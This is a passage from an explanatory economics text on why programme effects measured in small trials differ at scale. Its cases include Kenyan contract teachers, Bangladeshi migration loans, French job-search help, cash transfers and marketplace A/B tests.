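The journals appear to have been selective. Papers whose strongest result narrowly passed the usual threshold for significance outnumbered those that narrowly missed it by more than four to one, while the nudge units' results showed no such imbalance. Correcting for this selection lowers the average published effect to 3.2 points. In their 2020 working paper, DellaVigna and Linos concluded that selective publication, made worse by small samples, could account for the full gap. In the 2022 published version, they attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication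 and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. Neither figure can be very precise, because the corrected average has a standard error of 1.9 points.

Differences in delivery explain most of the rest of the gap. Academics more often approached people in person, while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails and reported stricter limits on what they could try. Such differences account for two thirds of the gap if the analysis leaves out statistical power. This explanation overlaps with selective publication, because researchers tend to test in-person nudges on small samples. Academics' direct involvement made no apparent difference, since the federal unit's trials averaged 1.0 point with or without it.

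Scale probably has little effect here, because a letter about one person's retirement savings has almost no influence on anyone else's. The units also tested different nudges on different problems, rather than expanded versions of the published pilots, so some published nudges may really work better than any of theirs.

DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to forecast the results. The median forecast for the nudge units was 4 percentage points, almost three times the true average, but the median among experienced nudge practitioners was 1.95. This fits the idea that asymmetric information contributes to disappointment, since people who had seen ordinary trials, including unpublished ones, expected much less than people who had mainly read journals.

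### Kenyan contract teachers under two managers

Earlier trials in Kenya and India had found that children learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts, at lower pay than civil servants and without their job security. In 2009 the Kenyan government decided to fund such teachers nationally. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) used the programme's pilot to test whether it mattered who ran it. The researchers randomly assigned 192 state primary schools across all eight provinces to three equal groups. One group got a contract teacher through the Ministry of Education, another got one on an identical contract through the charity World Vision, and the third got none.

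After 17 months, test scores in the World Vision schools were 0.18 standard deviations higher than in the control schools. In the ministry's schools the difference was 0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

These figures adjust for the schools' scores before the programme started. Without the adjustment, the effects are 0.15 for World Vision and 0.12 for the ministry, so the gap almost disappears. The ministry's schools happened to start with higher scores, so some of their later advantage over the control schools did not come from the new teachers. Bold and colleagues checked the randomisation and the tests, found no sign of tampering, and reasonably preferred the adjusted figures. But the result still depends on correcting for a chance imbalance, and the adjusted gap is only borderline significant in some of their calculations.

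Because each manager had 64 schools, the difference between the two groups comes mostly from how the programme was delivered. The ministry's schools received fewer monitoring visits and their teachers waited longer to be paid, though only the pay delays were associated with smaller gains in test scores. The ministry's schools also had a contract teacher for slightly less time, an average of 11.6 months compared with 13.0.

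The national programme also caused a scale effect. In October 2010, four months after the trial's teachers had started work, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them, and in September 2011 the government made them permanent. A charity employing 64 teachers would probably not have provoked a national union. The trial's teachers were not formally part of this dispute, but a teacher on a government contract who expects the job to become permanent is less motivated by the risk of losing it for poor work. Bold and colleagues found signs of this only among the ministry's teachers, and they describe their evidence on these mechanisms as tentative.

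Bold and colleagues' evaluation found no effect in the ministry's trial schools. The Economist's *More is less* summarised this as the government's reform having no effect, but the evaluation had no test results for pupils of the 18,000 teachers in the national programme. One version did seem to work under the ministry. It combined central hiring, higher pay and training for the parents' committees that supervised the teachers, and it raised scores by about half a standard deviation, but only four schools tried it. The national programme left out the committee training.

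### Migration loans in Bangladesh

The comparison from Bangladesh covers one programme in the same districts over ten years. In the rural north, work is scarce and food is expensive in the weeks before the main harvest, and many families eat less. Some send a member to work elsewhere, but others can't afford the bus fare. The programme, No Lean Season, offered landless households an interest-free loan of about $12, enough for one person's fare and a few nights' lodging.

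Mitchell and colleagues compare four years of randomised evaluations. The last column of the table gives the increase in the share of eligible households that sent a migrant in the two pilot districts. Without loans, 34% to 40% of households sent one.

| Year | Households offered | Share of eligible households offered in each treated village | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1,292 | 14% | 18 points |
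| 2014, few offers | 5,764 in both groups | 14% | 25 points |
| 2014, many offers | (as above) | 70% | 40 points |
| 2017 | 158,014 | 100% | 4 points |
| 2018 | 143,721 | 100% | 12 points |

The 2017 increase is indistinguishable from zero. In six neighbouring districts that joined when the programme expanded, the loans had no measurable effect in 2018, although people there had similar incomes, schooling and migration histories.

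Unlike in the coaching example, the researchers found no sign that migrants competed with each other for jobs. They tested for this by leaving some villages without loans in areas where all the surrounding villages had them. If loan recipients were taking jobs from other migrants, fewer people should have left these villages than left villages far from any loans. Slightly more did, though the difference was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. In 2014, too, the effect grew from 25 to 40 points as the share of households with offers rose, perhaps because people prefer to travel with neighbours. So the scale effect was favourable, as far as anyone has measured it. But the programme reached only about 5% of the region's rural households a year, and a larger one could still depress wages at the migrants' destinations.

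New districts explain part of the fall. *External Validity and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2022), an earlier draft, reported an average effect of 6 points across old and new districts, compared with 12 in the old ones. With a pilot effect of 25 points, the new districts therefore account for 6 of the 19 points lost, just under a third. With a pilot effect of 40 points, they account for less than a fifth. The 2023 version also reports that differences in the treated population can explain at most a third of the fall.

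The population had become better off since 2008, but this seems to matter little. When the researchers applied the effects measured for different kinds of household in 2008 to the 2018 mix of households, the predicted effect fell by less than one point. They could not make the same adjustment for weather. 2008 was unusually dry, while 2017 and 2018 were wet, with severe floods in 2017. Other evidence suggests that rain made only a small difference.

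#### Delegation risk

Mitchell and colleagues propose a different explanation, which they call delegation risk. In round numbers close to those of the pilots, 35 of every 100 eligible households will send a migrant with or without a loan, 25 will send one only if they get a loan, and 40 will not send one either way. Almost all of the programme's benefit comes from the 25. But nobody can identify them, because a household that takes a loan and sends a migrant looks the same whether or not it needed the loan.

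In the pilots, staff could approach everyone. Suppose instead that a loan officer has time to arrange only 30 loans and must arrange all of them to keep the job. The officer's safest choice is to visit families who migrated last year and are already preparing to leave. All 30 borrowers then migrate, but they would have done so without the loans, so the programme has no effect on migration. Families who already planned to leave may also be the first to apply, which would produce the same result even if the officer had no targets.

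A local microfinance organisation ran the expanded programme through two new loan officers at each participating branch, and the number of eligible households per branch rose more than tenfold. After the 2017 season, 85% of the officers said they had been hired with a target for the number of loans. The Economist reports that many seem to have been expected to sign up 450 migrants each. Lending in 2017 almost stopped when the total reached the planned 40,000. In 2018 the organisation dropped the explicit targets and lent to nearly 90,000 households, but officers who made too few loans were still unlikely to keep their jobs.

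Surveys after the 2018 season provide the most direct evidence. Only about half of the households that should have received an offer remembered one. Households with a recent history of migration or more adult men remembered offers more often, and they were also more likely to migrate without a loan. This suggests that officers concentrated on them, although people who already plan to travel may also be more likely to remember being offered the fare.

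Mitchell and colleagues also estimate how much attention each kind of household received in 2018. For households that needed the loan to migrate, it was 0.49 of the pilot's level, and for those that would have migrated anyway, it was nearly twice as high. In their equations, the 0.49 figure depends only on how many households migrated in 2018 and on the mix of households in the pilot, so it largely restates the fall in the effect. Delegation risk could be large enough to explain the fall, but other causes could produce the same number. The 2023 draft is labelled "preliminary and incomplete", and Mitchell still lists the study among his working papers.

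In the programme's own records, the share of eligible households that took a loan and migrated barely changed, from 42% in 2008 to 41% in 2018. A manager who judged the programme by those figures would have concluded that it worked as well as ever. Only a comparison with the control villages showed that most of the 2018 borrowers would have migrated anyway.

Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues (2019) warned in an earlier policy brief on the programme, *Lessons learned from a scaleup of a seasonal migration RCT in Bangladesh*, that administration can limit a programme at scale even if the service itself barely changes. More recently, BRAC International's *Administrative capacity, not technical design, is the main challenge for scale up* reached a similar conclusion about government versions of Graduation programmes, which typically give very poor households an asset, some cash and regular coaching.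 Charities still played a significant role in three of the four programmes it covers, often doing part of the work in the field, so a good result from one of those three would not show that the government could deliver the programme alone. BRAC's evidence is qualitative, and BRAC promotes these programmes.

### Smaller classes in Tennessee and California

The clearest example of rising supply costs is the history of class sizes. Starting in 1985, Tennessee's Project STAR randomly assigned more than 11,000 young children and their teachers to classes of either 13 to 17 or 22 to 25 pupils. Children in the small classes scored noticeably higher. Later analyses have largely upheld this finding, so there is little reason to think it was an estimation error.

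In 1996 California began paying schools to cut early primary classes from about 30 pupils to 20. Almost every district took the money, and they all needed teachers at the same time. Tennessee's class-size experiment had needed relatively few extra teachers, but California's schools had to find many thousands within a few years and hired large numbers of people without experience or full certification. Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin, in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement* (2009), found that smaller classes raised mathematics and reading scores, but that the influx of inexperienced and uncertified teachers offset part of the gain, especially in schools with many poor and minority pupils.

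The shortage resulted from scale, because one district could have hired good teachers from its neighbours but the whole state could not. If somebody had foreseen the shortage, Tennessee could have imitated its result in a small trial and estimated B by putting novice, uncertified teachers in some of its small classes. The two states are not perfectly comparable, because California started from larger classes and did not reduce them as far. California also introduced the policy nearly everywhere at once, so Jepsen and Rivkin had no randomised control group and relied on year-to-year changes in class size.

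### Larger studies and programmes that kept their effect

In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (2020), Eva Vivalt found that larger studies report smaller effects across many kinds of development programme. Selective publication could produce this pattern without any programme becoming less effective, because a small study needs a large estimate to reach statistical significance. Vivalt also found that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after she controlled for sample size. Selective publication can't easily explain this second finding, which looks more like a difference in how well the programmes were delivered, as in Kenya.

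Neither finding measures the effect of scale, because a large study can still treat a tiny share of the population. The nudge units reached 23 million people, but across 126 trials.

Some programmes do keep their effect when expanded. The Indian charity Pratham groups children by reading level instead of age, and Banerjee and colleagues, who described the Bihar anti-corruption reform, also tracked this method through several expansions. An early trial in two cities raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations in its second year. When Bihar and Uttarakhand gave ordinary teachers the training and materials during the school year, scores showed no detectable gain, mainly because the teachers carried on with the normal curriculum. In Haryana, the government set aside an hour for the method and had its own officials supervise it, and reading scores rose by about 0.15 standard deviations. In Uttar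 Pradesh, Pratham's staff ran short, intensive camps in government schools, which raised scores by more than 0.6 standard deviations.

The teaching method therefore worked at a larger scale, but only after its developers had failed twice and changed how they delivered it. Programmes that leave staff less discretion may be easier to expand. Bold and colleagues give the example of mass deworming, in which a government can hand out the same pill that a charity did. Mitchell and colleagues expect little delegation risk in a text-message campaign, because the millionth message takes no more effort to send than the first.

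### Testing full-scale conditions from the start

In *Optimally generate policy-based evidence before scaling* (2024), List argued that researchers should include tests of scale in the first trial instead of waiting for a successful pilot. The first trial is usually an efficacy test, which gives the idea its best chance. A tutoring experiment, for example, could have one group with hand-picked tutors and another with tutors hired at the normal wage from whoever applied. The first group would provide an estimate of the effect under the best conditions, and the second an estimate of the effect with the kind of tutors an expanded programme would hire, before anyone had spent money on expansion.

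This costs more, because each group has to be large enough to give a clear answer. Testing only under ordinary conditions is also risky. Mitchell and colleagues see a pilot as a proof of concept. In Bangladesh, the pilot established that some families stayed at home because they couldn't afford the bus fare, and earned much more if they were given it. A pilot run by overstretched loan officers might have found no effect, and the researchers could have wrongly concluded that the families didn't need the money. List's proposal avoids this mistake if the trial keeps the group with ideal conditions.

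A trial that treats only a few people does not measure the scale effect, even if its staffing is realistic. Bold and colleagues could study the union's reaction in Kenya only because the government hired 18,000 teachers while their trial was running.

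## Experiments that vary the share of people treated

Researchers can measure the effect of scale directly if they have many separate markets. They treat a small share of people in some markets and a large share in others, then compare the markets. The usual method is a two-stage experiment, also called a saturation design.

1. The researchers randomly assign each market a share of people to treat, such as 0%, 50% or 100%.
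2. Within each market, they randomly choose that share of people and treat them.

The first step makes markets with different shares comparable, and the second makes treated and untreated people in the same market comparable.

Suppose the charity from the coaching example works in 60 towns, each with 1,000 applicants for 200 jobs. It coaches nobody in 20 of the towns, half the applicants in another 20, and everyone in the remaining 20. The average chances of getting a job would be as follows.

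| Share coached | Coached applicants | Uncoached applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 20% |
| 50% | 26.7% | 13.3% |
| 100% | 20% | – |

In terms of Y(z, s), the average outcome of people with treatment z when a share s gets it, the charity can make three comparisons:

- The direct effect compares coached and uncoached applicants in the same towns, Y(1, s) − Y(0, s). At a share of 50% it is 13.3 points.
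- The spillover effect compares uncoached applicants in the half-coached towns with applicants in the towns without coaching, Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0). It is −6.7 points.
- The full-scale effect compares fully coached towns with towns without coaching, Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0). It is zero.

If the charity compared only the fully coached and uncoached towns, it would still find the full-scale effect of zero, but it might conclude that coaching does nothing for anybody. The half-coached towns show that coached applicants do gain, and that uncoached applicants lose as a result.

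### Job-search help in France

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) used this design in France to test help for unemployed graduates under 30, most of whom had been looking for work for at least six months. The researchers sorted 235 local job markets into 47 groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they randomly assigned each market a different share of eligible graduates to be offered help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then chose those graduates at random. Private agencies offered them intensive help, including weekly meetings with a caseworker. An agency earned three quarters of its maximum fee only if the graduate found a job lasting more than six months and was still in work half a year later.

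Earlier studies had compared areas where different shares of people received such help, with mixed results. But nobody had assigned those shares at random, so the areas could have differed in other ways that affected employment.

The table shows results after eight months for the 11,806 people surveyed who had not reported having a job at the start. The outcome is a stable job, meaning a permanent contract or a fixed-term contract of at least six months. In the markets without the programme, 37.6% had a stable job. Differences are in percentage points.

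| Share offered help | Offered help, compared with others in the same market | Not offered help, compared with the 0% markets | Offered help, compared with the 0% markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +2.4 | −1.2 | +1.2 |
| 50% | −0.5 | −2.6 | −3.1 |
| 75% | +3.9 | −3.9 | 0.0 |
| 100% | – | – | +2.0 |
| All programme markets | +2.5 | −2.1 | +0.3 |

An ordinary trial would have reported the 2.5-point difference in the bottom row. Most of that difference seems to come from graduates who were not offered help doing worse than they would have without the programme. Their losses also grow with the share of people offered help, as expected with displacement.

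The individual estimates are imprecise, though. The pooled loss of 2.1 points has a standard error of 1.3 and is significant only at the lenient 10% level. The direct estimate of the full-scale effect, from the 100% and 0% markets, is a gain of 2.0 points with a standard error of 1.4. That is compatible with no gain and also with the full gain an ordinary trial would have estimated. The experiment makes displacement likely but doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain at full scale.

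One reason is that the programme treated few of the people competing for jobs, even in markets where the assigned share was 100%. Eligible graduates made up on average 19% of young jobseekers, and only 35% of those offered help accepted it, so the programme reached roughly 7% of young jobseekers in these markets. In slides from 2012, *Job Placement and Displacement*, the researchers ask whether they had "the right labor market". Some of the displaced jobseekers may have been people the study never surveyed, such as less educated applicants for the same posts.

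The results for weak job markets are clearer. Among graduates in high-unemployment areas who entered the experiment as the 2008 recession began, those offered help were 6.6 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those not offered it. Elsewhere the difference was 1.5 points. But in the high-unemployment areas, the graduates not offered help were 7.7 points less likely to have a stable job than similar graduates in markets without the programme, so the losses were at least as large as the apparent gain. An ordinary trial would have shown only the 6.6-point difference, which would have supported using the programme in depressed areas during a recession.

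Crépon and colleagues explain this with a model of job search. Let θ be the number of vacancies for each unit of search effort, and f(θ) the rate at which an ordinary jobseeker finds work. Help multiplies a person's effective effort by a factor e greater than 1, so that person finds work at the rate e·f(θ). As more people get help, total effort rises. If employers respond by creating vacancies in proportion, θ stays the same and nobody loses. If they can't create that many, θ falls, and jobseekers without help find work more slowly. In a recession, a shortage of jobs limits employment more than a shortage of effort does, so most of the benefit of extra effort comes from getting ahead of other jobseekers.

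The researchers also calculated the programme's effect per 1,000 participants. After eight months, 57 more of them had found stable jobs compared with other graduates in the same markets, but only 36 more compared with graduates in markets without the programme. The programme markets contained about 2,300 eligible non-participants for every 1,000 participants, and a loss of 2.1 percentage points among them amounts to 48 jobs. On these figures, job losses exceeded gains, but the researchers warn against taking the negative total seriously because its margin of error includes zero.

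Non-participants included many graduates who had turned down the offer, and they faced the same competition as those who never received one. Someone scaling up a trial in which nearly everybody accepted might expect half the benefit if half the people accept, and overlook the losses that the other half may suffer.

The difference in stable employment between graduates offered help and their neighbours had largely disappeared by 12 months, and there was no lasting gain at 20 months. The programme had mostly helped some people find work sooner while others waited longer.

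### An Indian employment scheme that raised private wages

Competition made the French programme look better than it was. In India, the indirect effects of a reform accounted for most of its benefit.

India's rural employment guarantee scheme pays people for work on public projects. In the state of Andhra Pradesh, the government introduced biometric smartcards to improve wage payments. It randomised the order in which 157 sub-districts, averaging 62,500 people each, received them. *General equilibrium effects of (improving) public employment programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2023) found that the reform raised the earnings of households in the scheme by 14% and reduced poverty by 26%.

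Only 14% of the extra income came from the scheme itself. The remaining 86% came from other work, because private employers paid higher wages and hired more people. If private employers respond only when a whole area gets the reform, a trial on a few scattered households would have found about a seventh of the gain.

Private employers hired more people after wages rose, and Muralidharan and colleagues think this happened because employers had enough local power to hold wages down. Suppose a landowner employs 10 workers at 100 rupees a day, and each worker produces crops worth 150 rupees. To attract an eleventh, the landowner has to offer 110 rupees and pay everyone else the same. The wage bill goes up from 1,000 to 1,210 rupees, so the extra worker costs 210 rupees and isn't worth hiring. Now suppose the public scheme reliably offers 110 rupees. The landowner has to pay all workers that much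 anyway, so an eleventh costs only 110 rupees and is worth hiring. Wages and employment both rise, and the landowner earns less.

The data fit this account fairly well. Workers demanded higher wages to accept a job, returns to land fell, and employment grew more in villages where fewer people owned most of the land. Ideas for India's *How reforming India's workfare programme raised private sector earnings* adds that landholders had vehemently opposed the scheme when the government first introduced it. The number of non-farm businesses also grew quickly, probably because better-paid workers spent more locally.

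This experiment varied the treatment between whole sub-districts rather than between people in the same sub-district. This design can measure the reform's total effect on an area, but it is less suited to separating the direct effect from the indirect one. To separate them, the researchers had to rely on the source of people's income and on evidence about wages, land and hiring.

### Cash transfers in Kenya and the Philippines

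If most families in a village receive cash, they may bid up the price of food, or shops may stock more and hire people. Experiments have found both results.

*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment across 653 villages in rural Kenya, in which more than 10,500 poor households received one-time payments of about $1,000. The payments totaled over 15% of local GDP. Recipients consumed more and owned more afterwards, which a small trial might also have found. But households that got no money also benefited substantially, as did local firms, and prices hardly rose. The researchers estimate that each dollar transferred increased local economic activity by $2.50.

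A dollar can do this by being spent more than once. If people spend 60 cents of each extra dollar locally, whoever receives the 60 cents spends 36 cents of it locally, and so on. The total is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …, which equals 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. This works only if local businesses can produce more when demand rises. If every shop and farm were already at its limit, the extra spending would just raise prices.

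Filmer, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children*, found that a cash programme for poor households raised the price of perishable foods in some markets in the Philippines. Among children there whose families did not receive the money, the rate of stunting, or being very short for one's age, rose by 11 percentage points, from about 32% to 43%. The harm was still present two and a half years after the programme began.

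Perishable foods are expensive to bring in from far away, so local supply can't easily keep up with demand. According to the World Bank, the foods that became more expensive were also rich in protein, which children need to grow. The effects were larger in remote villages and in villages where the transfers added more to total income. *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Nonbeneficiary Children*, an earlier version of the study, reports that the transfers raised income in the typical programme village by 15%, close to the figure for Kenya. How easily local markets could meet demand is therefore a more likely explanation than the size of the transfers for why non-recipients gained in one country and lost in the other.

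The earlier version also reports that price rises and stunting increased with the share of households in the programme. This trend is weaker evidence than equally precise French results would be, because the Philippine programme selected poor households. Villages with more recipients were therefore probably poorer, and poverty itself may make children more vulnerable to expensive food.

Even if the cash had done nothing for recipients' children, a trial that compared them with their neighbours' children would have shown an 11-point benefit, because stunting rose by 11 points among the neighbours' children.

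### Medicare and the RAND insurance experiment

Scale can also enlarge a treatment's main effect by making new services worth providing, as with health insurance in the United States. In the 1970s, the RAND Health Insurance Experiment randomly assigned people to insurance plans to see how coverage affected their use of medical care. Most economists concluded from its results that the spread of insurance could explain only a small part of the rise in American health spending.

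The United States introduced Medicare, a public insurance programme for older people, in 1965. It increased coverage much more in regions where few older people already had hospital insurance than in regions where many did. By comparing these regions, Amy Finkelstein estimated in *The Aggregate Effects of Health Insurance* (2007) that Medicare raised hospital spending by over six times as much as studies of individuals would have predicted.

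Finkelstein suggests that hospitals invest differently when a whole market gains insurance. Suppose a hospital needs 200 patients a year to cover the fixed cost of a cardiac unit, and 120 patients in its area can pay. If insuring everyone would add 100 patients, a trial that insures 1% of the population adds one. The unit doesn't open, and the trial shows no effect on cardiac spending. Once everyone is insured, there are 220 patients, the unit opens, and spending rises by the cost of treating all of them. *The Effect of Medicare on Medical Expenditures, Mortality, and Spending Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, mentions suggestive evidence that hospitals adopted new cardiac technologies faster after Medicare began.

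The sixfold figure is somewhat uncertain. Medicare was not a randomised experiment, and regions with little insurance in 1965 might have increased their hospital spending faster even without it. The RAND experiment also took place a decade later, when medical care was different. The NBER summary of an earlier draft puts the ratio at over four rather than over six, so the number evidently depends on the analysis. An error of either size would still be large for a government budgeting for universal insurance.

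### Models that replace separate markets

When researchers can't treat whole markets, they can try to calculate the full-scale effect from a model. The tuition study by Heckman, Lochner and Taber shows how much such a model has to include. It found that a subsidy would raise enrolment by only about a tenth as much as standard estimates implied.

Standard studies of tuition subsidies estimate how much lower fees raise enrolment by comparing young people in places with different fees. They then use past wages to predict what the extra graduates will earn. Heckman and colleagues object that this leaves out how wages change as graduates become more common, and the taxes needed to pay for the subsidy. Their model calculates schooling, wages and taxes together.

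It also means that a universal subsidy can deter some people from going to college. Suppose two school-leavers, Ana and Ben, are deciding whether to enrol. A degree would add 10,000 to Ana's lifetime earnings and cost her 10,500, so she does not enrol. It would add 60,000 to Ben's and cost him 59,500, so he does. Now the government pays everyone 1,000 towards the cost, and the influx of graduates reduces the earnings gain from a degree by 3%. Ana loses 300 of her gain but receives 1,000, so she now enrols. Ben loses 1,800 and receives 1,000, so he no longer enrols. Heckman and colleagues call these "two way flows". They violate a common assumption in studies of individuals, that a subsidy may persuade some people to enrol but never deters anyone.

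A model of this kind can evaluate a policy that nobody has tried, but researchers have to specify many details, including how wages respond to the supply of graduates and what school-leavers expect to earn.

*Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, by Evan Munro, Stefan Wager and Kuang Xu, uses a much smaller model. It combines an ordinary randomised trial inside one large market with an estimate of how people respond to prices. It approximates the full-scale effect as the sum of a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the usual difference between treated and untreated people at current prices. The indirect effect is the change in everyone's outcomes caused by the treatment's effect on the price.

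To find the price change, they use excess demand, the amount that buyers want minus the amount that sellers offer. In a market with one good,

indirect effect = (D / k) × r,

where D is the effect of the treatment on excess demand, k is how much excess demand falls when the price rises by one unit, and r is how much the average outcome rises with the price.

In the fertiliser example, treating every farmer raises yields by 20%, which reduces excess demand by 20% of the crop, so D = −20. If each 1% increase in price reduces excess demand by two thirds of 1% of the crop, then k = 2/3 and the price has to change by −20 ÷ (2/3) = −30%. A farmer's income is proportional to the price, so r = 1 and the indirect effect is −30%. Adding the direct effect of +20% gives a loss of 10%.

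The true loss, from the earlier calculation, is 16%. The estimated loss is too small because it extends the effects of a small change in a straight line. If the trial had treated half the farmers, and the price had fallen in proportion to the share treated, the price would have been down 15%. The direct effect would then have been 17% of the original income and the indirect effect −33%, for a total of −16%. This matches the true loss exactly in this example, but wouldn't in general.

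Researchers still need to know k and r. On an online marketplace, they can add small random fees to some people's transactions and small discounts to others', then measure how much each person's buying and selling changes. Because the fees and discounts average out to zero, the market price stays nearly the same. Munro, Wager and Xu tested their estimates on a simulated marketplace, where they could calculate the right answer. This test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold.

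The assumptions are that the market has many participants, that prices balance supply and demand, and that people affect one another only through prices. The last two would have failed in France. Crépon and colleagues found no significant effect on wages, even though graduates without help seemed to lose jobs to those with it. Researchers who looked for spillovers only through wages would have missed this. In Kenya, too, non-recipients benefited substantially while consumer prices barely changed. A two-stage experiment can detect such effects even if researchers haven't predicted how they would spread.

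### Markets that overlap and markets with no equal

Two-stage experiments assume instead that treating people in one market does not affect people in another. This was plausible in the French experiment because most young people looked for work near home. Only 17% of eligible graduates who found a job had moved to take it. The results also held when the researchers left out the region around Lille, where treated and untreated markets bordered each other. Any remaining spillover between markets would probably have led them to underestimate displacement, because the comparison markets would have experienced some of it too.

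Overlap is much harder to avoid within a single city, because people commute and a programme in one neighbourhood can change wages in all the others. In *Urban Public Works in Spatial Equilibrium*, Franklin, Imbert and colleagues (2021) studied a public employment programme that started in randomly chosen neighbourhoods of Addis Ababa, the capital of Ethiopia. They used commuting data to estimate each neighbourhood's exposure to the programme, and combined this with a model of the city's labour market. They estimated that the complete programme raised private wages by 18.6%. This estimate relies on the model as well as the randomised start, because no neighbourhood was fully outside the city's labour market.

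Larger markets overlap less, but there are fewer of them, and the number of markets limits how precisely researchers can measure spillovers more than the number of people does. The French study had 235 markets and still could not distinguish the losses at a 25% share from those at a 75% share. An experiment with five large regions would be much less likely to do so.

If the whole country is one market, the comparison can miss the scale effect completely. Suppose a government subsidises college in half its regions, chosen at random, and graduates move freely to wherever pay is highest. The extra graduates reduce the wage premium across the country to some new value a′. As in the earlier algebra, let V(a, c) be the net value of college when the premium is a and the cost is c, and let p be the subsidy. The difference in the value of college between subsidised and unsubsidised regions is then

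V(a′, c − p) − V(a′, c).

The premium is the same in both terms of the comparison. Wages have fallen in the control regions too, so the comparison does not detect the fall. Although half the country's students get the subsidy, the experiment still measures the kind of effect that a small trial would.

Adding regions would not help, because they would all share the same premium. The researchers would need a second country with its own labour market, and a good that trades at one world price has no second market to compare. They could compare grain prices before and after most of the world's farmers adopted a new seed, but they would have to separate the effect of the seed from the effects of weather and fuel costs in those years.

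## Small live tests on online platforms

Online platforms can run randomised trials much more cheaply than governments can. An A/B test shows one random group of users a new version of a page and another group the old one, and within days analysts can compare how much the two groups click, book or buy. Holtz and Aral (2020), in *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments*, note that companies usually want the full-scale effect. A simple comparison of the two groups can give a badly wrong estimate of that effect, because buyers on a marketplace share the same stock and sellers compete for the same buyers' attention.

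Suppose a travel site has 220 rooms for a weekend and 1,000 visitors. With the old page 20% of visitors try to book, and with a new page 30% do. The site tests the new page on half its visitors. If more people try to book than there are rooms, chance decides who gets one.

| Page shown | Visitors | Try to book | Get a room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old page for everyone | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Test: new page | 500 | 150 | 132 |
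| Test: old page | 500 | 100 | 88 |
| New page for everyone | 1,000 | 300 | 220 |

The test shows 132 bookings against 88, a rise of 50%. When the site gives everyone the new page, bookings rise by 10%.

With the old page, each half of the visitors would have made 100 bookings. In the test, visitors with the new page made 32 more, but 12 of those were for rooms that the control group would have booked. These 12 bookings count twice in the comparison, as a gain for one group and a loss for the other, so the gap between the groups is 44.

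A smaller test would not help. If only 10 visitors saw the new page, everyone who tried to book would get a room and the control group would lose nothing. The test would still show a 50% rise, because 10 visitors are too few to show that the rooms will run out.

### Airbnb's test of two kinds of test

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues measured this bias on Airbnb, where hosts rent out homes, in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (2025). From 16 to 21 March 2019, Airbnb raised guest fees on some of about 2.6 million listings and lowered them on the rest. The researchers wanted to know whether the measured effect depended on how they assigned the fees.

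They sorted the listings into clusters of up to 1,000 that people tended to view in the same search session. In a random quarter of the clusters, they assigned the higher or lower fee separately to each listing. In the other three quarters, they gave every listing in a cluster the same fee, much like the fully treated and untreated towns in a two-stage experiment.

The higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing when the researchers randomised by listing, but it reduced them by only 0.277 when they randomised by cluster. This is probably because guests who see expensive and cheap listings side by side switch to the cheap ones, which they can't do if every listing costs more. About 20% of the first estimate, give or take 9 percentage points, therefore came from interference.

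That 20% is a minimum, because guests also compare listings from different clusters. Holtz and colleagues use a simple model in which a listing's bookings are, on average,

α + βZ + γρ.

Z is 1 if the listing has the higher fee and 0 if it has the lower one, and ρ is the share of its competitors with the higher fee. The full-scale effect is β + γ. Randomising by listing gives both groups about the same ρ, so the test measures only β. Randomising by cluster measures β + qγ, where q is the share of each listing's competitors that are in its own cluster. Airbnb's results imply that β is −0.345 and qγ is 0.068, but the true q is unknown. If q were 1, the full-scale loss would be 0.277 bookings, and randomising by listing would overstate it by a quarter. If q were a half, the loss would be 0.209 and the overstatement about two thirds.

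A company that relied on the simple test would overestimate how sensitive its guests are to fees, and would probably set its fees too low. The error may also vary by location. In the travel example, buyers compete for scarce rooms, but on Airbnb the listings compete for guests, so the bias there should be larger where guests are scarce. Holtz and colleagues estimated the bias at 29% in those areas and 12% elsewhere, but the difference was not statistically significant.

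Randomising by cluster reduces precision, which is why the margin of error is so wide even with millions of listings. Another option is a switchback experiment, in which the company alternates the whole marketplace between two versions. The versions never run at the same time, but this design works poorly for Airbnb because guests often return over days or weeks before they book, and so would see both.

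### Users who learn to ignore advertisements

Users also change their habits over time. Google researchers studied this in search advertising, where people who see many poor ads gradually stop looking at them (ad blindness), while people who see good ones may click more.

Suppose a search page shows two advertisements and users click each one 5% of the time, which gives 10 clicks per 100 searches. The company adds a third. At first users click at the old rate, so there are 15 clicks. But the rate then falls towards 3%, closing half the remaining gap each month. After two weeks there are still about 13 clicks, so a short test would favour the third advertisement. After three months there are 9.75, and eventually there are 9.

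Detecting a slow change in habits requires a longer test, but running the test for longer is not enough, because seasons and unrelated changes to the site can easily hide the change in habits. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to isolate it.

- When the test ends, the company shows both groups the same page. In the example, users who had three advertisements for three months would click each one 3.25% of the time and the others 5%. Since the pages are now identical, the difference must come from what users learned earlier.
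- During the test, the company also shows the new page to a fresh random sample of users each day, for that day only. Comparing them with the long-term group reveals the learning as it happens.

In tests of ten changes to Google's advertising, users' willingness to click rose or fell smoothly towards a new level, depending on the quality of the advertisements they had seen. The studies usually lasted about three months. Google then cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

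Learned ad blindness is an effect of time rather than scale. Each user learns from the pages they see, so a long enough test on 1% of users would detect it. But experiments that randomise users can't capture how advertisers and website owners react, as Hohnhold and colleagues point out.

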